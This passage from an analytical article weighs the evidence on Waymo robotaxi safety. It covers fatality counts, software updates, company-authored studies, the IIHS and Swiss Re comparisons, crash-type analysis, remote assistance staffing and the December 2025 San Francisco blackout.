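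Speed is a more serious worry, because the hub covers only ordinary streets, and a low injury rate there is weak evidence about the death rate on freeways. Understanding AI describes a crash from October 2025 in which a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The Waymo stopped in the right-hand lane, and just over two minutes later an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, but they could easily have died. Waymo's comparison would exclude the crash even if they had, because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo.

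Waymo's own figures are also weak evidence that deaths have fallen by less than serious injuries. The hub's city rates imply that two of Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or worse were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix. The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe, which is in the Phoenix area, match those locations, so they are probably two of the three. Among human drivers, only about one in twelve crashes with a serious injury or worse would be fatal, if the national rate of fatal crashes applies on these streets.

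With only three crashes, this may be chance. It may also be that Waymo prevents most of the serious crashes a careful driver can prevent, so those that remain are mostly ones that no driver in its position could, such as being hit by a car going 98 miles per hour. Waymo's two fatal crashes are about 60% fewer than the five or so expected of human drivers, with a very wide margin of error. Piper is probably right that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that they are in 95% fewer.

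### Deaths and serious injuries in one category

Zipper objects that Waymo "lumps fatalities together with serious injuries", a category where data are more likely to be missing. Waymo replies on the hub that counting serious injuries without deaths would be misleading, because a technology that killed people instead of injuring them would look safe. That is a good reason to include deaths in the wider category, but it doesn't justify leaving out a separate count, which would take one line and need no statistical test.

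The concern about missing data is partly justified. Waymo marks a case as unknown until it has the police report, so even a publicly known death could be missing from the total for a while. If some serious injuries are missing too, that would help explain why deaths make up so much of the category.

The hub's main page doesn't give the number of unknown cases. If ten of them all turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 78%, and it would take 55 serious cases to eliminate the reduction entirely. Missing reports could therefore make the published figure too high, but they are very unlikely to account for the whole difference.

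### Old miles and new software

Waymo keeps changing its software, so its total mileage combines miles driven by many versions. Liu doubts that it is fair to pool versions 1.0 to 3.0 and compare them with human drivers. Koopman told Zipper that a bad update could turn the car into a "death machine" by next Tuesday, and that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update.

A recall in December 2025 shows why software updates worry critics. Waymo's cars had been driving past stopped school buses, and Missy Cummings suggested that a flawed update might be the cause. Waymo would not address that possibility directly, but Victor said that "every major software update undergoes rigorous ...", including real-world driving and simulation.

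According to The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school*, Waymo's cars in Austin kept illegally passing school buses after the company said it had updated the software, and the school district had counted 24 alleged violations by 14 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists an open investigation into one from 12 January. Victor's reply describes a process, and that process failed to catch a dangerous behavior here, whether or not an update introduced it. Crash rates would be slow to reflect such behavior, because most illegal passes hit nobody. Koopman expects people to keep judging robotaxis incident by incident for years, particularly when children are at risk.

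On the hub, Waymo defends combining software versions by pointing out that researchers also combined different versions of automatic emergency braking, even across manufacturers. The comparison is imperfect because one faulty update could reach all of Waymo's cars, while a flaw in one manufacturer's braking system wouldn't affect the others. Waymo argues more convincingly that its mileage has grown so fast that recent versions account for most of the total. More than half of its miles date from after September 2025. Its reduction in injury crashes was 82% both at the end of 2025 and six months and 100 million miles later, so no update in that period raised the overall crash rate much.

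Koopman's proposal would work well for injuries. Waymo now drives about 17 million miles a month. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to have about 65 injury crashes, and Waymo, at its own rate, about 12, so a marked deterioration would soon be visible. Waymo could publish these figures for each major release. For deaths, restarting the count with each version would make it almost impossible to tell whether Waymo was safer than human drivers. Even if a version lasted six months, human drivers would be expected to have only about two fatal crashes over the same distance, so a version with none would be very weak evidence of greater safety.

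## Company authorship, outside checks and remote assistance

Nearly every comparison so far uses Waymo's own mileage figures, and most also use its benchmark. Waymo employees chose the method, wrote the three main papers and decide what to publish on the hub. Henry Liu gave this as the main reason he couldn't judge Waymo's record. He told Zipper that the numbers look "very good and promising", but that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and that "we don't have the raw data".

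Critics object, without pointing to a particular mistake, that Waymo has a commercial interest in the result and that its researchers could make many small choices, each defensible, that all favour the company. Waymo can respond by letting outsiders check those choices, but a similar result from outsiders who made their own choices would be more convincing.

### Peer review, open data and the RAVE checklist

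Trent Victor replied to Zipper by pointing to the dozens of peer-reviewed articles that Waymo employees have co-authored. The three main papers appeared in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention. Its anonymous reviewers can judge whether a method is sound and whether the conclusions follow from it, but reviewers don't normally audit a company's mileage logs. The latest of the three papers covers 56.7 million miles, and Waymo now applies the same methods to almost five times as many miles in hub updates that don't go through a journal.

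Waymo disputed Liu's remark about raw data, and it was right about crash counts. Outsiders can rerun its calculations from the files on its hub, which also list the human crashes and miles in each map cell. Kelsey Piper of The Argument asked Timothy Lee of Understanding AI whether Waymo was holding back any key information about its crashes, and Lee could think of nothing obvious. Lee's team regularly reviews Waymo's crash reports and has occasionally found errors in them. But the files don't include the controlled experiments Liu also wants, which would hold weather and road conditions constant.

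Outsiders can't verify the 271.3 million miles Waymo reports. But at the human benchmark rate, Waymo's 182 injury crashes would correspond to about 48 million miles, so Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold for its injury crash rate to be no lower than the benchmark.

Waymo also says its research follows the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which sets out good practice for such studies. The checklist recommends, for example, reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, and reconciling the different thresholds at which companies and human drivers report crashes. The advice is sensible, but Waymo helped write it, with Scanlon as lead author and Kusano and Victor among the 14 co-authors. Waymo's researchers also assessed their own 2025 paper against the checklist, so the paper's conformity is weak evidence of independence.

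Lee agreed that the analyses would be more credible if they came from someone else, but told Piper in January 2026 that "no one else has picked up the baton". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its own comparison six months later.

### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, covering every company that runs automated cars. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They discarded about a quarter of these, mostly because the car was off the public road, a person was driving it, or the incident wasn't a crash.

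The three authors then read the narratives of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes, maybe or no, and counted every maybe as a yes. That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles.

Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, against 1.28 for Waymo. The rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, based on 14 crashes. The results for crashes of all severities varied widely by city:

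| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Two crashes are too few to conclude anything about Austin. In San Francisco, the gap between Waymo and human drivers is small because of crashes without a known injury. Waymo had about 1.25 of these per million miles and human drivers had 1.13. That human rate is half the one in Los Angeles and a third of the one in Phoenix, so San Francisco's police probably record fewer minor crashes. Waymo's rate of injury crashes in the city was about three quarters lower than the human rate. The Phoenix result may be too favourable to Waymo, because Arizona's reporting threshold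 was only $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

The main weakness is that three people judged the severity of crashes from short and often redacted descriptions. They were confident that 25 of the 64 Waymo crashes they counted were reportable, and counting only those would raise the reduction to 88%. But they also rejected 308 other driverless Waymo crashes as too minor. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so it would match human drivers if they had wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308.

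Federal records mention police involvement in 16% of the rejected crashes across all companies, which is some evidence of how often the rejections were wrong. If the same share of Waymo's 308 rejected crashes were added back, its rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

The study relies on Waymo's mileage and is still a preprint, submitted to a journal. It stops at the end of 2024, so it covers less than a fifth of the miles Waymo has now driven. The institute paid for the work itself but has some ties to Waymo. Teoh and Kidd helped to write the RAVE checklist, and Waymo's hub quotes the institute's chief research officer praising the company's transparency. Even so, the study used its own method and got a similar result for injuries.

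IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's announcement that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that federal data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The researchers want regulators to require every company to report its mileage. Waymo told Axios, for the article *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, that it supports stronger reporting requirements.

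### Two benchmarks for San Francisco

The institute and Waymo agree much less about how often human drivers crash. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues use a human rate of 1.27 per million miles. The benchmark on Waymo's hub is 6.71, more than five times as high.

Removing the underreporting correction lowers Waymo's benchmark to 4.56, which is still 3.6 times the institute's rate. The correction therefore explains about 40% of the original gap between the two figures.

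Geography probably explains much of the rest. The institute used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate at the time. Waymo uses only the counties where it operates, then applies its location adjustment, which gives more weight to denser neighbourhoods.

The difference in years matters less. The institute averaged 2022 to 2024, while Waymo's benchmark goes back to a paper that first appeared in 2023. In the institute's data, San Francisco's human injury rate fell from 1.39 in 2023 to 1.09 in 2024, but only because the official mileage estimate jumped by 28%, which the institute suspects may be an error. Even if the rate were 1.39 in every year, Waymo's uncorrected benchmark would still be 3.3 times as high. The published rates don't show how much of this gap comes from the area and how much from the location adjustment, though an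 outsider could work it out from the hub's map-cell file.

The choice of benchmark changes Waymo's reduction in San Francisco as follows:

| Comparison | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's hub | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Waymo's hub, no underreporting correction | 0.67 | 4.56 | 85% |
| Institute's study | 0.31 | 1.27 | about 75% |
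| Waymo's hub rate, institute's benchmark | 0.67 | 1.27 | 47% |

The institute's reduction isn't far below Waymo's because its method also lowers the Waymo rate. For example, it generally leaves out crashes in which someone complained of pain but then left the scene, whereas Waymo counts any alleged injury. The last row is deliberately unfair to Waymo, since it compares all alleged injuries with only the injuries that police recorded, and over a wider area. Even then, Waymo's rate is about half the human one. Waymo's San Francisco rate is therefore lower than the human rate with any of these benchmarks, but the 90% figure depends heavily on Waymo's choices.

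### Insurance claims and crash types

Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo reports on its hub that its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

The study also found that Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Newer safety equipment therefore accounts for little of the difference between Waymo's claim rates and those of human drivers.

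The claims study is less independent than Swiss Re's name suggests. Four of its six authors, including Victor and Scanlon, also wrote Waymo's 7.1-million-mile crash study. Waymo's hub still lists the claims study as under peer review. It has the same problem of company authorship as the crash studies, so its main value is that it uses a different kind of data.

A study from autumn 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Its author, Doyeon Jang, used a language model to classify the federal narratives and compared them with a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes.

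The rear-end result is the most informative. Every two-car rear-end crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Sudden braking by the driverless cars could explain some of this imbalance, though Jang found no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact.

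Exaggerated mileage could not produce these patterns. But the mix of crashes doesn't show how often a fleet crashes. Waymo had 79% of the driverless crashes, and leaving it out barely changes the rear-end ratio, although the estimate becomes very uncertain. Fleets with worse safety records may therefore show the same pattern.

Jang's study also tests the institute's judgement about which crashes were reportable. Using a similar standard, the language model classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's count of reportable crashes rose in proportion, its overall reduction would fall from 68% to about 61%.

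A more worrying finding is that the companies' wording influenced the model. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed the automated car hitting the other vehicle, but the model's output matched in only seven. People may read the narratives more critically, but the finding is a reason for caution about Understanding AI's conclusion that human mistakes caused most of Waymo's recent serious crashes. It matters less for the institute's crash rates, which don't depend on fault.

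Outside authorship doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The New York researchers whose retraction Nessen reported had no need to please Waymo, and their mistake exaggerated the danger of its cars severalfold.

### What remote staff do

Missy Cummings argues that a company can't call its cars safe without describing the "human babysitting" behind them. Zipper describes the staff who do this work as remote backup drivers who occasionally take the controls.

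Waymo told Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, that it has never used remote driving on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some US remote assistance workers can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to leave a traffic lane, but Waymo says this has happened only in training. Normally the car sends a question, a worker answers it, and the car's software determines whether to follow the advice.

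The journalist Junko Yoshida complained after the San Francisco blackout that nobody seemed to know how many remote staff Waymo had per car, where they worked, how it hired them or what communication delay it allowed. Waymo gave most of the answers in *Advice, not control* (February 2026). About 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. All must hold a driving licence and pass background checks, drug tests and a review of their driving history.

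Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that half of Waymo's remote assistance staff are in Arizona and Michigan and half are in the Philippines. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about nine feet in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter a lot for remote steering but very little for a stationary car waiting for advice. Waymo did not report its worst delays or state a maximum.

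The most important number is how often staff help the cars. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo has one person for every 43 cars, so its staff can't be supervising each car continuously, but they could still be answering many short questions. Markey's office has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate.

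Remote advice can also cause mistakes. Markey's report cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but the software didn't reject it in this case.

None of this biases the crash rates, which measure the cars together with whatever human help they received. If remote staff prevent crashes, passengers and other road users benefit. Cummings's objection is stronger as a warning about the future, because crash rates might rise if Waymo spread its staff across many more cars or if too many cars needed help at once.

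### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described what happened next in a filing to California's utilities regulator, which also oversees driverless passenger services. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. From about 5 p.m., these requests far exceeded the normal volume, and the replies slowed down. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

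Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymos operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, and emergency workers moved two cars. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that a stop followed by remote help doesn't prove the car needed it.

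Cummings had correctly suspected that remote assistance played a part. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they request help less often. The company first claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then released it voluntarily but reserved the right to keep similar data secret in its quarterly reports.

### What the audit and federal data leave out

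When Zipper asked about remote assistance, Waymo pointed to an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Waymo (2025) had announced the audit the month before the blackout. The auditors reviewed the remote staff's training and working practices, watched them work for several days, and concluded that the programme followed an industry consortium's best-practice guide. They separately audited how Waymo manages its safety case, the formal argument that its cars are safe enough to drive without a human.

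This is useful evidence that Waymo has proper procedures and follows them. But an audit of practice can't show how often cars need help, how often the advice is wrong or how many crashes it prevents. It also can't show that the system will cope with an unusual surge in requests, as the blackout demonstrated a few weeks later. To measure how remote help affects crash rates, researchers would need to know which crashes involved it and how many miles the cars drove with and without it.

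The federal crash reports don't provide this information. Their field for the type of driver or operator has a single "remote" category that covers both giving advice and steering from a distance. Companies also fill in the field differently. In the institute's data, every driverless crash marked "none" was Waymo's and every one marked "remote" alone was Cruise's. Waymo uses remote assistance too, so a researcher who took the field literally would wrongly conclude that its cars had no human help.
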